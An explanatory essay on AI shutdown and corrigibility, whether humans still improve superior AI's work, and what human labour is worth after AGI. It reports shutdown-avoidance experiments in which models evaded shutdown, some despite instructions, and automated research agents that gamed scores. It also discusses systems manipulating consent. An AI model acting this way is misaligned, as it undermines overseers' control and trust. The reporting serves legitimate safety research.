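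The off-switch game treats a person's verdict only as evidence. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) illustrates what this leaves out with his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog would rather eat it, but prefers to drop it if asked. Similarly, a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on may be harmful, and it also means that carrying on would disregard what someone has asked for. A machine that cared about respecting requests would still have a reason to stop after taking account of all the evidence the request provided.

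One way to build this in would be to give the machine a penalty $k$ for acting without permission. If an action is worth $+g$ with probability $p$ and $-g$ otherwise, and the person errs with probability $e$, the machine now waits when

$$k \ge g\,(p + e - 1) .$$

Suppose the machine is completely certain and the person errs 5% of the time. A penalty of 0.5 is enough to make the machine wait when $g$ is 10, but the penalty has to be 500 when $g$ is 10,000. Any fixed penalty will therefore be too small if the stakes are high enough, and people would most want to be asked about high-stakes decisions.

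Benavoli and colleagues propose giving a shutdown instruction strict priority over the task. The machine first rules out every option that would disobey the instruction, then chooses among the rest by how well the task would go. No benefit to the task, however large, can outweigh the instruction. Whether the machine prefers to shut down or stay on also depends on which the person tells it to do. Benavoli and colleagues admit that this would be hard for a machine to learn from examples of people's preferences.

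A strict rule also has drawbacks, because the machine would obey foolish or malicious instructions too. Designers would have to decide who may give permission and for what, and they would exclude, for example, a toddler in a car. No one could approve each of the thousands of small steps that a busy assistant might take in a day. But a user could give permission in advance, for example to book any hotel below a certain price, and withdraw it whenever she liked. The assistant would then have to ask only about the decisions she had kept for herself.

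A system that can accurately predict people's answers still needs to ask their permission, but it can also manipulate them more easily when it asks. If it knew how someone would respond to every possible wording, it could choose one that would get a yes. The person's agreement would then reflect the system's choice more than their own. For permission to mean much, the system would also have to word the question fairly and accept a refusal even if it could have talked the person out of it.

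A system could know what people want and still not accept such a rule. If it were indifferent to human wishes, it could predict a refusal perfectly and treat it as an obstacle. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that even the off-switch result assumes a machine that is already trying to serve a person's preferences, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. The paper proposes a way to modify any goal so that a system pursuing it will accept correction.

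Some experiments suggest that explicit instructions can greatly reduce how often AI systems avoid being shut down. Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which language models working through mathematics problems were warned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The models o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped avoiding shutdown altogether once the instruction explained how to comply. Complying meant little more than leaving mathematics problems unfinished, so these results are weak evidence about what a more capable system would do if it had to give up something it valued highly.

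## Do people still improve the work of a system that is better than they are?

Apart from giving permission, a person may be worth consulting because she catches mistakes that a better system makes. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90% of the time, while a person is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, 100 questions will on average divide up like this:

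| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 63 | 27 |
| System wrong | 7 | 3 |

The person can help only with the seven questions that she gets right and the system gets wrong. If she overrules the system on five of those, and also on two of the 27 where it was right, the pair gets 93 right. But if she can't tell the two kinds of disagreement apart and overrules the system half the time they disagree, the pair gets

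$$90 + 3.5 - 13.5 = 80 .$$

Her overrides help only if more than half of them are correct. She is right in 7 of the 34 disagreements (21%), so she needs some sign of when to trust herself, such as being unusually sure.

She must also make different mistakes from the system. If she is wrong on all ten questions that the system gets wrong, she can't correct any of them, and every override loses a point. A better system also leaves her fewer mistakes to correct. If it were right 99% of the time and their mistakes were still independent, they would disagree on 304 of every 1,000 questions, and she would be right on seven of those.

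With forecasts, nobody has to choose between the two answers, because they can be averaged. Suppose a system's sales forecasts have a typical error (standard deviation) of $\sigma_s = 10$ and a manager's have one of $\sigma_p = 20$, and neither is consistently too high or too low. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the best weight to give the manager is

$$w = \frac{\sigma_s^2 - \rho\,\sigma_s\sigma_p}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_p^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_s\sigma_p} .$$

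If her errors are unrelated to the system's, her forecast should get a weight of 0.2, which lowers the typical error from 10 to 8.9. Weighting the two forecasts equally would raise it to 11.2. If their errors correlate at 0.5, the company should give her forecast no weight.

### Human and computer chess teams

In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the world's highest-rated chess player, played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both could consult a computer during the games. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers shortly before. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Many people took the win as proof that a person and a computer together were better than either alone.

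Neither event measured what the people contributed. The match in León had only six games. The amateurs ran several engines, so some of their advantage may have come from comparing the engines' suggestions, which a program could also do. A proper test would have had the same computers play the same opponents without human help.

Engines have become much stronger since then. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states that a person working with an AI system now plays chess worse than the system alone. The page gives no date or data, and the claim supports the book's argument about the danger of superintelligence. It is still plausible, because both partners see the whole board and the person has no information that the engine lacks. Someone who overrules a much stronger engine will usually be wrong. The change must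 have come gradually after 2005. It perhaps came later in correspondence chess than in fast games, because correspondence players have days to direct an engine's analysis.

### What experiments on teams have found

Researchers have tested teams more carefully outside chess. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. To compare tests with different scales, the researchers divided each difference in average score by the standard deviation of the scores:

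$$g \approx \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{team}} - \bar{x}_{\text{best alone}}}{s} .$$

Teams of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations ($g = -0.23$). On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, that is a loss of 2.3 points. The true loss may be smaller, because picking the higher of two measured averages slightly overstates how well the better one does. Teams did better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. An employer who only compared her staff's work before and after they got an AI system could therefore see a real improvement without learning that the system would have done better without them.

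The average conceals an important difference. When people were better than the AI system, teams beat both by 0.46. When the system was better, teams did worse than the system by 0.54. Two tasks from a single study, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI system for both, show the contrast:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
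| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

On the bird task, the AI system's advice removed nearly half of people's mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for judging whether the system has classified a review correctly.

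Teams also did better at creating things such as texts or images than at choosing from a fixed list of options. On creative tasks, they beat whichever of the person or the system did better alone by 0.19, but with only 34 results this gain could be due to chance. One possible reason is that creative work is easier to divide, with the person supplying an idea and the system filling in the routine parts.

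In over 95% of the systems studied, the person saw the AI system's answer and then made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI system in advance. Those teams gained 0.22 on average, which could have been due to chance. Telling people how confident the system was, or why it had chosen an answer, made no significant difference.

Most of these experiments used AI systems that sort or predict instead of writing text. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the comparison for generative AI and found the same pattern across 420 papers. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 but did worse than the better partner alone by 0.35. The two studies' margins of error overlap, so this doesn't show that teams have got worse. Dividing the work between the partners was associated with better results this time, although the experiments that did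 so may have differed in other ways.

The newer study has its own weaknesses. Only 171 of its 1,955 results included the AI system working alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. The study also covers only peer-reviewed work, so it provides little evidence about the newest models.

*Will AI find us useful to keep around?* also claims that doctors who use AI to diagnose patients often do worse than the AI alone. It cites no trials, but we would expect this from the earlier results wherever the system is the better diagnostician and the doctor makes the final decision. If a test gives both the same written case, the doctor also loses one of her main advantages, the ability to examine the patient.

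### How much of AI research do people still do?

AI developers have access to their newest systems and strong reasons to use them, so their research is a good place to look for work that no longer needs people. However, most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the figure was below 1% in February. "Leads" means that the system completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. It is the second highest of six levels on a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Anthropic reported no fully autonomous work in anything it measured.

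凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic arrived at the number. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, had Claude investigate how staff carried them out, and had a separate copy of Claude grade the level of automation. The figure is therefore Anthropic's own and depends on its own model's judgement. It also doesn't measure how much supervisors improve the work, because someone who approves everything would count as supervising just as much as someone who regularly catches serious mistakes.

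OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

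These figures also come from OpenAI itself, and an AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded. An intervention might rescue a failing project, but it might also be an unnecessary suggestion or a change of mind about what to build. OpenAI would have to repeat some of the tasks without the interventions to find out how much they helped.

### Automated researchers against human ones

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study, came closer to such a test. It set agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in smaller models, including deception and flattery. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score on a set of public tests and tried again, for up to 48 hours. Separately, 28 people with experience in AI safety research had up to eight hours each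 to propose a method for the same tests. On all seven faults that people worked on, the agents' best method beat the best human one, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

The agents could repeatedly see how their ideas performed and improve them, which the people could not do. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so it probably includes some luck. Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, compared with an average of 20% for six people's proposals. The best human proposal came much closer, and Claude's best method scored 20% better than it did. Chen and colleagues say they don't regard the result as a direct comparison.

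They also tested whether human ideas helped the agents. In 30 runs, the agents began with a method one of the researchers had proposed, but were free to change or abandon it later. In another 30, they chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well, so a few hours of expert advice added nothing measurable on these problems. All the agents had read the same published research, so the experiment could not measure how much that research helped.

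People had also decided which faults mattered and which tests would measure them. Without those tests, the agents would have had no score to improve. Some agents also tried to cheat. Anthropic's monitoring flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, most of them from agents that had resubmitted the same method hoping to score higher by chance.

### When there is no score to improve

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on problems with no such score. They took the central questions from two research papers that were not yet public and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who had written the two papers reviewed the agents' work and rejected both attempts, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

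The agents did all the engineering themselves, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Their early ideas resembled the researchers' own, but they dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

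The agents also had AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the problems that the human experts later found. But the reviewers listed serious problems alongside minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. A person who knew no more than the reviewers might still have helped by saying which criticism was fatal.

This is still only a possibility, because Kirgis and colleagues did not test agents with human advisers. They studied two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the attempts. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions. Both companies have since released stronger models.

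AI systems' judgement also seems to be improving. According to gentic.news, Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step in a research session with the choice a person had made. Claude's was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. These are again the company's own figures, reported second-hand. Even at 64%, a researcher who could recognise when her own choice was better would still improve the work.

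### Which human contributions have lasted

People now add little by suggesting chess moves, and they add less than they used to by writing or fixing research code. They still choose the aims of research. OpenAI reports that its staff set priorities, choose which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system, and that very little of what its agents write is high-level planning. A company may keep those decisions because it is responsible for them, even if its staff don't plan better than the agents would.

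Checking the work still takes a great deal of human time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at the company, since Claude writes code faster than people can read it. If writing once took 60% of a project's time and review took 40%, making the writing ten times faster speeds up the whole project by only

$$\frac{1}{0.4 + 0.6/10} \approx 2.2$$

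times. A bottleneck like this gives a company a strong reason to automate the review as well, unless the reviewers catch enough mistakes to justify the delay.

Whether people still improve the work depends on how easily they can spot its errors. Anyone can see that a program has crashed, but everyone may miss a subtle error in an argument about whether a future AI system is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated safety research could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. A person who can't recognise such errors slows the research without making it safer. Other AI systems could do some of the checking, and *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* argues that a superintelligence could design advisers more varied than people. But Vaccaro and colleagues, who used a second company's model to check their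 own agents, caution that models from different families may make similar mistakes.

People are most clearly useful when they know something the system doesn't. A nurse may know less medicine than a diagnostic system but notice that a patient is sweating, which nobody has written in his notes. Because she has different evidence, she makes different errors, and she can correct the system without being the better diagnostician. She could keep this advantage even as the system gets better at medicine. A camera would remove part of it, but would not replace what the patient tells her in private, if he is willing to tell her and not a machine.

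## What would human work be worth once machines could learn all of it?

A nurse who notices what a diagnostic system misses is useful to her hospital, but her pay also depends on what the same help would cost without her. If machines could learn every job, employers would always have an alternative to hiring a person. People might still sell their data or their labour, and some would own the machines, but it isn't obvious that any of these would earn them much.

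### Data as a product

Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026), in *A Model of the Data Economy*, treat data as something that firms produce and trade. In their model, every sale tells a firm something about its customers or costs, and the firm uses this to forecast the best way to produce next time. The precision of its forecast, $\Omega$, is one divided by the expected squared error. Some of what happens next is pure chance, with variance $\sigma_u^2$, so no data can help to predict it. In one version of the model, the average quality of the firm's product is

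$$\mathbb{E}[A] = \bar{A} - \frac{1}{\Omega} - \sigma_u^2 ,$$

where $\bar{A}$ is the quality that a perfect forecast would allow.

Suppose $\bar{A}$ is 10 and $\sigma_u^2$ is 1. Raising the precision from 1 to 2 improves quality from 8 to 8.5. Raising it from 10 to 20 adds ten times as much precision but improves quality only from 8.9 to 8.95, and no amount of data can raise quality above 9. Data alone therefore can't keep an economy growing. Farboodi and Veldkamp show that it could do so only if perfect forecasts made infinite output possible and nothing relevant to production were random.

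Firms would still need new data to keep their forecasts accurate, and the best-informed firms would have the most to replace. If the best way to produce drifts at random with a variance of 0.1 each month, a firm whose forecast has a precision of 1 keeps 91% of that precision after a month, while a firm with a precision of 100 keeps only 9%.

Supporters of treating data as labour, including Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra, Eric Posner and Glen Weyl, are more optimistic about its value, arguing that more data makes new uses possible. A system might learn to recognise single words from a modest collection of recordings, and to follow a conversation from a much larger one. Each use has diminishing returns, but the total value of data can keep rising if new uses appear quickly enough. Farboodi and Veldkamp also allow for continued growth if firms use data for research and development, because each improvement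 adds to the last. The disagreement is largely about whether data only helps firms do familiar things better or also helps them invent new ones.

Even if data became more valuable, the people who supplied it might not earn much, because a company can reuse a recorded lesson without paying for it again. If it pays a physiotherapist $20,000 to record how she assesses an injured knee, and its system then assesses ten million knees, her lesson costs a fifth of a cent per knee. Physiotherapists could bargain together for a share of the revenue, but anyone who sold the same lesson separately would undermine the agreement.

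People already exchange much of their data for free or cheaper services. Farboodi and Veldkamp estimate that official US output for 2018 was up to 6% too low because it left out the value of this data. Six percent would be about $3,800 per resident. Paying people in cash for their data would not leave them that much better off, because companies would probably charge for services that are now free. People also produce this data by buying things, so someone who lost her wages and had little to spend would produce less of it.

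### What comparative advantage guarantees

Economists often argue that people would still have work even if machines were better at everything, because of *comparative advantage*. A party has a comparative advantage in a product if it gives up less of other output to make it than anyone else would. Suppose a machine and a person can each produce the following in an hour:

| | Reports | Meals |
|---|---|---|
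| Machine | 60 | 20 |
| Person | 1 | 2 |

The machine could write three reports in the time it takes to cook a meal, whereas the person could write only half a report in the time she takes to cook a meal. She therefore has a comparative advantage in cooking, although the machine cooks ten times as fast. If a meal trades for two reports, she can get four reports for an hour of cooking, but could write only one in that time. The machine's owner also gains, because he gets each meal for two reports instead of three.

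Both sides in the example can gain from trade, but she isn't guaranteed any particular wage. The machine can cook the two meals she makes in an hour in six minutes, so nobody will pay her more for an hour of cooking than for six minutes of machine time. If the machine rents for $100 an hour, she can earn up to $10 an hour. If machines become more plentiful and the rent falls to $5, she can earn at most 50 cents. Her comparative advantage hasn't changed, but if the ingredients of a meal still cost $3, she now has to work at least six hours to buy them. Cooking only for herself wouldn't avoid the problem, since she would still have to buy the ingredients.

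*On comparative advantage and AGI* argues that comparative advantage determines who should do which task to maximise output, not what anyone gets paid. The essay points out that about a billion people in Africa can't afford a healthy diet today, so a market wage doesn't guarantee a decent living.

*Plentiful, High Paying Jobs in the Age of AI* argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs even if AI systems became better than people at everything. In the cooking example, this would require machine time to stay expensive, which could happen if machines were scarce and needed for more valuable work than cooking. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* describes a radiologist who keeps the cases that call for judgement because the computing needed for one of them could read thousands of routine scans instead. It also warns that if computing becomes cheap enough, the wage floor will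 fall too.

### When a wage depends on the price of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what would happen to wages if people knew how to do all valuable work with computers and the supply of computing kept growing. He uses the term *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) for this knowledge. (Restrepo, an economist at Yale, has also sat on an economic advisory council for Anthropic since May 2025.)

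In his model, human work keeps some value after AGI because a computer that replaces a worker can't do something else at the same time. If a computer needs ten hours to do an hour of a bookkeeper's work, and could produce $2 of output an hour elsewhere, the bookkeeper's wage settles at $20 an hour. Her employer would use computers if she earned more, and other employers would compete to hire her if she earned less, because each hour of her work would free $20 worth of computing.

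For workers who compete with computers in this way, the general formula is

$$W(s) = A \times \mathrm{CEU}(s) ,$$

where $A$ is what a unit of computing produces and $\mathrm{CEU}(s)$, the *compute-equivalent units* of skill $s$, is the computing needed to replace an hour of it. If a worker can do several tasks, she does the one that would take the most computing. A nurse who can replace 5 units by updating records or 40 by calming a frightened patient should leave the records to a computer.

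The wage stops rising once it reaches this level, but the economy doesn't. Suppose a unit of computing produces one unit of output, and the whole workforce can replace 50 units of computing:

| Computing | Total output | Wages | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 50 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 1,050 | 50 | 4.8% |
| 10,000 | 10,050 | 50 | 0.5% |

Workers earn as much in the last row as in the first, yet their share of income has almost disappeared.

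Restrepo's figures give some idea of how far away this might be. He puts the world's present computing capacity at about $10^{21}$ operations a second and a human brain's at $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$. At the lower figure, 8 billion brains would perform $8\times10^{25}$ operations a second, 80,000 times the capacity of all existing computers. If computing capacity doubled every two years, it would match that total in about 33 years and exceed it a hundredfold some 13 years later. These dates are much less reliable than the overall trend, because the number of operations in a brain may be a poor guide to how many a computer needs to do the same work.

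Restrepo shows that computers eventually take part in all *bottleneck* work, meaning work that has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, rather than specialising in some of it and leaving people the rest. If people alone produced food while computers produced everything else, the food supply would soon limit the growth of the whole economy, and it would become profitable to use computers for food as well. This is consistent with Ricardo's theory of trade. When one trading partner is much larger than the other, it can produce both goods, and its costs set their relative price.

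People might keep some *supplementary* work to themselves, meaning work that doesn't have to expand for the economy to grow. Restrepo suggests hospitality and live performance as possible examples. But these jobs wouldn't provide rising wages either. If a musician's wage rose above the cost of the computing that could replace her, employers would use computers. She keeps her job because enough people want such work that her wage stays below that cost.

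### Would workers be better off than before?

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI. They could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so they would work outside it only if they earned at least as much there. Individual workers can still lose, especially if a technical advance suddenly ends the shortage of their skill.

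The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because the earlier economy in Restrepo's proof has no computing. A zone that reproduced today's living standards would need factories, land and energy, and would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. Restrepo says his argument fails if the economy relies on finite resources other than computing and skill, although he expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

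Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, start with workers who already have machines. They divide work into tasks that differ in complexity and assume that machines can do more complex ones each year. People do best when machines are plentiful but can't do everything, because the people who do the remaining tasks are then scarce. If machines can do a fraction $\Phi$ of tasks, labour stays scarce only while

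$$\frac{K}{L} > \frac{\Phi}{1-\Phi} ,$$

where $K$ is the amount of capital (machines, buildings and equipment) and $L$ is the amount of labour, in units that accomplish equally much. Otherwise there aren't enough machines for all the tasks they can do, and some people have to work at those tasks for what a machine would earn.

Korinek and Suh's simulations start with 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour. If capital stayed at that level, wages would fall to a machine's earnings once machines could do 82% of tasks, even though only people could do the other 18%. But automation also encourages investment, which can keep labour scarce for longer. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital.

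In the simulations, wages depend heavily on the tasks that machines can't yet do. In the "business-as-usual" scenario, machines take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year and some always remain. Output grows by roughly 2% a year and wages rise with it. In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do everything after 20 years. Wages rise slightly but collapse before then, while output goes on to grow by 18% a year. If full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In a fourth scenario, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse, but start recovering around the ninth year as investment catches up.

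Under the formulas in these simulations, a worker's wage starts at about 1.4 units and falls to 0.5 after full automation, a loss of nearly two thirds. A worker with no machines would also earn 0.5. This explains much of the apparent conflict with Restrepo. Workers after AGI can be at least as well off as workers without machines but much worse off than workers today, who benefit from machines that require human labor.

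### How wages could fall below subsistence

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, reaches a bleaker conclusion by adding resources that nobody can produce more of. He assumes that AI systems can fully substitute for workers, so that running more of them has the same effect as adding workers. With labour $L$, capital $K$ and land $W$, output is

$$Y = A\,L^a K^b W^c, \qquad a+b+c=1 ,$$

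where $A$ now stands for the level of technology. The wage is the extra output from one more worker. If labour and capital both grow by a factor of $s$ while land stays fixed, the wage is multiplied by $s^{-c}$.

With $c = 0.1$, a thousandfold increase in labour and capital cuts wages in half. Doubling productivity through better technology would cancel the loss. Wages therefore fall without limit only if AI systems keep multiplying after technology has stopped improving. Barnett argues that technological improvement must stop eventually, since growth of 1% a year would multiply productivity by about $10^{129}$ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good argument that improvement can't go on forever, but we can infer little from it about the next century.

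Wages could fall sooner if AI systems multiplied faster than the factories and railways they need. If output is proportional to labour raised to the power 0.6, multiplying labour by 100 while everything else stays fixed cuts the wage by 84%. AI systems would also help to build factories and invent better methods, so Barnett doesn't treat a fall in wages as certain. He guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100.

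In an economy with only human workers, starvation eventually stops wages from falling, because it reduces the supply of labour. AI systems need electricity instead of food. If they can do a person's work with less energy and land than it takes to feed her, their owners can keep adding them even after her wage is too low to buy enough food.

Tabarrok, an economics blogger, disputes the assumption that AI systems are perfect substitutes for people. In *What About The Horses?*, he also argues that investment would raise wages, as it did in the past while the supply of human labour grew enormously. A commenter on the essay replies that a new human worker takes about 20 years to produce, while another AI worker takes about 20 minutes. Investment would have to keep up with a much faster increase in labour, and it cannot create more land on Earth.

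The models disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about what is scarce and what machines can do:

| Source | Assumption that drives the result | Wages in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Restrepo | Only computing and human skill are scarce | Level off at the cost of replacing the worker |
| Korinek and Suh, business as usual | Some tasks always need people, and automation is slow | Rise with output |
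| Korinek and Suh, AGI | Machines can do every task | Collapse to what a machine earns |
| Barnett | Land and energy are scarce, and innovation runs out | Fall below subsistence |

When Korinek and Suh add a scarce resource such as minerals to their model, wages peak after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and labour stops being scarce after 25. Automating research raises wages again. Korinek and Suh think both effects are likely to matter but do not combine them in one model.

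### What happened to working horses

Working horses are the usual example of labour that lost its value. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900* quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark, who writes that the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after the Industrial Revolution. Railways had taken over long-distance haulage, but horses still ploughed fields and pulled wagons over short distances. By 1924 there were fewer than two million. Clark adds that every horse could have stayed in work at a low enough wage, but that wage wouldn't have paid for its feed.

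The fall in the United States was larger. Southeast AgNet (2026) reports that farms had over 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 4.1 million in 1954. Over the same period, the number of tractors rose from about 246,000 to nearly 4.7 million. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* explains that earlier inventions such as canals and railways replaced horses in some jobs but left them others, whereas tractors and motor vehicles gradually became good enough for nearly all the jobs horses did.

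Horses presumably always had a comparative advantage in something, but they also needed land. According to *Reshaping the Landscape*, about 27% of all harvested American cropland went to feeding horses and mules between 1880 and 1920, and the area peaked at 93 million acres in 1915. A farmer who replaced his horses with a tractor could use that land to grow crops to sell. In Barnett's argument, computers similarly compete for the land that feeds people.

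However, horses owned nothing and bought nothing, whereas people own land, houses and companies, and can vote for a share of what other people own. A person who lost their job to a machine could still live on income from their property. Tabarrok (2025), in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, argues partly on these grounds that AI will not make human labour redundant. He says people will control the wealth that AI creates and will direct it into human pursuits. He returned to the comparison with horses in *What About The Horses?* (2025) because many readers had raised it.

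Ownership protects people's incomes more directly than it protects their wages. Wages benefit only if owners spend their money on other people's work, and an owner might still choose a cheaper robot over a human cook. Someone who owns nothing would depend on that spending. The comparison with horses therefore shows that a useful worker can become too expensive to feed, but it doesn't show that people would go hungry.

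### Work that people want a person to do

Owners might pay for human work because they value having a person do it. The interview *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, presents the "relational sector", where the relationship with another person is part of the service, as one candidate for what stays scarce. For example, a couple might want a friend to sing at their wedding even if a machine could sing better.

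If people always spent 5% of their income on services they wanted from a human, wages would never fall below 5% of income, and spending on those services would grow a hundredfold if the economy did. Labour's share of income would not fall to zero, as it does in Restrepo's result, because no amount of computing could replace what these customers wanted. Restrepo doubts that people would keep this preference. He asks whether they would insist on a human therapist if they could have a team of superhuman experts at any hour, or keep a sick child from better treatment because it lacked a human touch.

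His examples are services that people buy for the result, where the case for a machine is strongest. Chess is more encouraging, since people still enjoy playing one another decades after computers surpassed them. But most players don't earn a living from it. Fans may pay a great deal to watch a few champions, and a recording can entertain millions without employing another player. Care for children or the elderly could provide many more jobs, because each carer can give full attention to only a few people at once.

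*But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that the remaining horses are still around largely because people like them. This preference for the original saved only a small part of the horse population. A similar preference would do more for human workers if it covered a large share of spending, as it might if people strongly preferred human company.

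Laws could also reserve work for people. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society chooses to keep human, such as the work of priests, judges and lawmakers. They find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. The number of jobs matters more than how important they are. For example, a law requiring a human signature on every loan would create little work if one clerk could sign a thousand an hour.

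Keeping enough work for people could be very expensive. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, a government slows automation from the fourteenth year onwards to maximise wage growth. Wages rise steadily instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually forgoes almost all of what it could have produced. A government could instead let the machines work and tax their owners, which would leave far more to share. A human monopoly on judging would also be hard to defend if machines were clearly fairer. And customers might not know whether they were dealing with a person, since a robot priest could make deliberate mistakes to pass as human.

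Scarce computing is the least permanent protection for human work. When AI systems suddenly become able to do a new kind of work, there may be too few chips to do all of it, so people keep some of the jobs. But the shortage makes chips very profitable, so companies build more. Korinek and Suh expect the extra profit to disappear after an adjustment period, which they say may be long. In Restrepo's model, computing keeps some value even after that because it always has other uses, but wages no longer rise with the economy.

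### Why today's employment figures can't settle the question

Employment figures for 2026 can test forecasts about the next few years. TIME's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* reports a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. If hiring for those jobs stayed strong throughout, he would be wrong about the timing. But the figures come from an economy in which machines can't do all human work, so we can't use them to find out what happens once machines can.

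Wages can rise now and still collapse later. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, wages grow before they fall, so early wage growth doesn't distinguish that scenario from business as usual. Demand for horses also held up before it collapsed. England had a record number of working horses in 1901, and American farms in 1920 still had about a hundred horses and mules for every tractor.

Job losses now would not show what human work would be worth once machines could learn all of it, either. Wages might recover after a burst of automation if enough difficult tasks remained and investment caught up. Employers also cut jobs for other reasons, such as high interest rates or weak demand, and may hire fewer people in one occupation while hiring more in another.

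More specific evidence would help choose between the models. Researchers could find out whether customers pay extra for a person in occupations where machines can already do nearly everything. They could follow workers who lose those jobs to see whether they find work that machines still do badly, and at what wage. They could also compare the wage for a task with the full cost of having a machine do it. Wages that fell along with that cost would support Restrepo's account for those tasks, but would not show that machines will eventually learn the rest.

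### Living without a wage

Low wages need not make people poor. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that full automation would probably leave most people vastly better off even as their wages collapsed, because people can also live on income from investments and other sources. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in this conclusion. But if the economy grows enough, income from other sources could more than replace the lost wages.

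Suppose output per person rises from 1 to 10 while labour's share falls from 60% to 5%. The average wage falls slightly, from 0.6 to 0.5, and income from capital rises from 0.4 to 9.5 per person. A 10% tax on that income, divided equally, would give each person 0.95. Someone who owned nothing and earned the average wage would then have 1.45, more than twice as much as before. If her wage fell to zero, she would still have 0.95, which is more than the 0.6 she used to earn.

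Restrepo mentions that governments could distribute the money as a universal income, or treat computing as a public resource, much like land, whose returns belong to everyone. Giving people shares in the companies would also spread the income, though some would sell their shares or lose them in a bad investment. If computing were concentrated in a few countries, people elsewhere would also need a claim on income earned abroad, which their own governments could not simply tax.

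It is less clear why those who controlled the machines would go on sharing. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the danger the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" of some oil-rich countries. A government that lives on oil revenue depends less on its citizens' work and taxes, so it has less reason to educate or listen to them. Drago and Laine expect AI to give governments and companies a similar income that doesn't depend on ordinary people.

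Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in their work on "gradual disempowerment" that states and markets have served people partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. As AI systems take over these roles, people could lose influence through many small decisions that each seem reasonable, without any AI system seizing power or any official intending the result.

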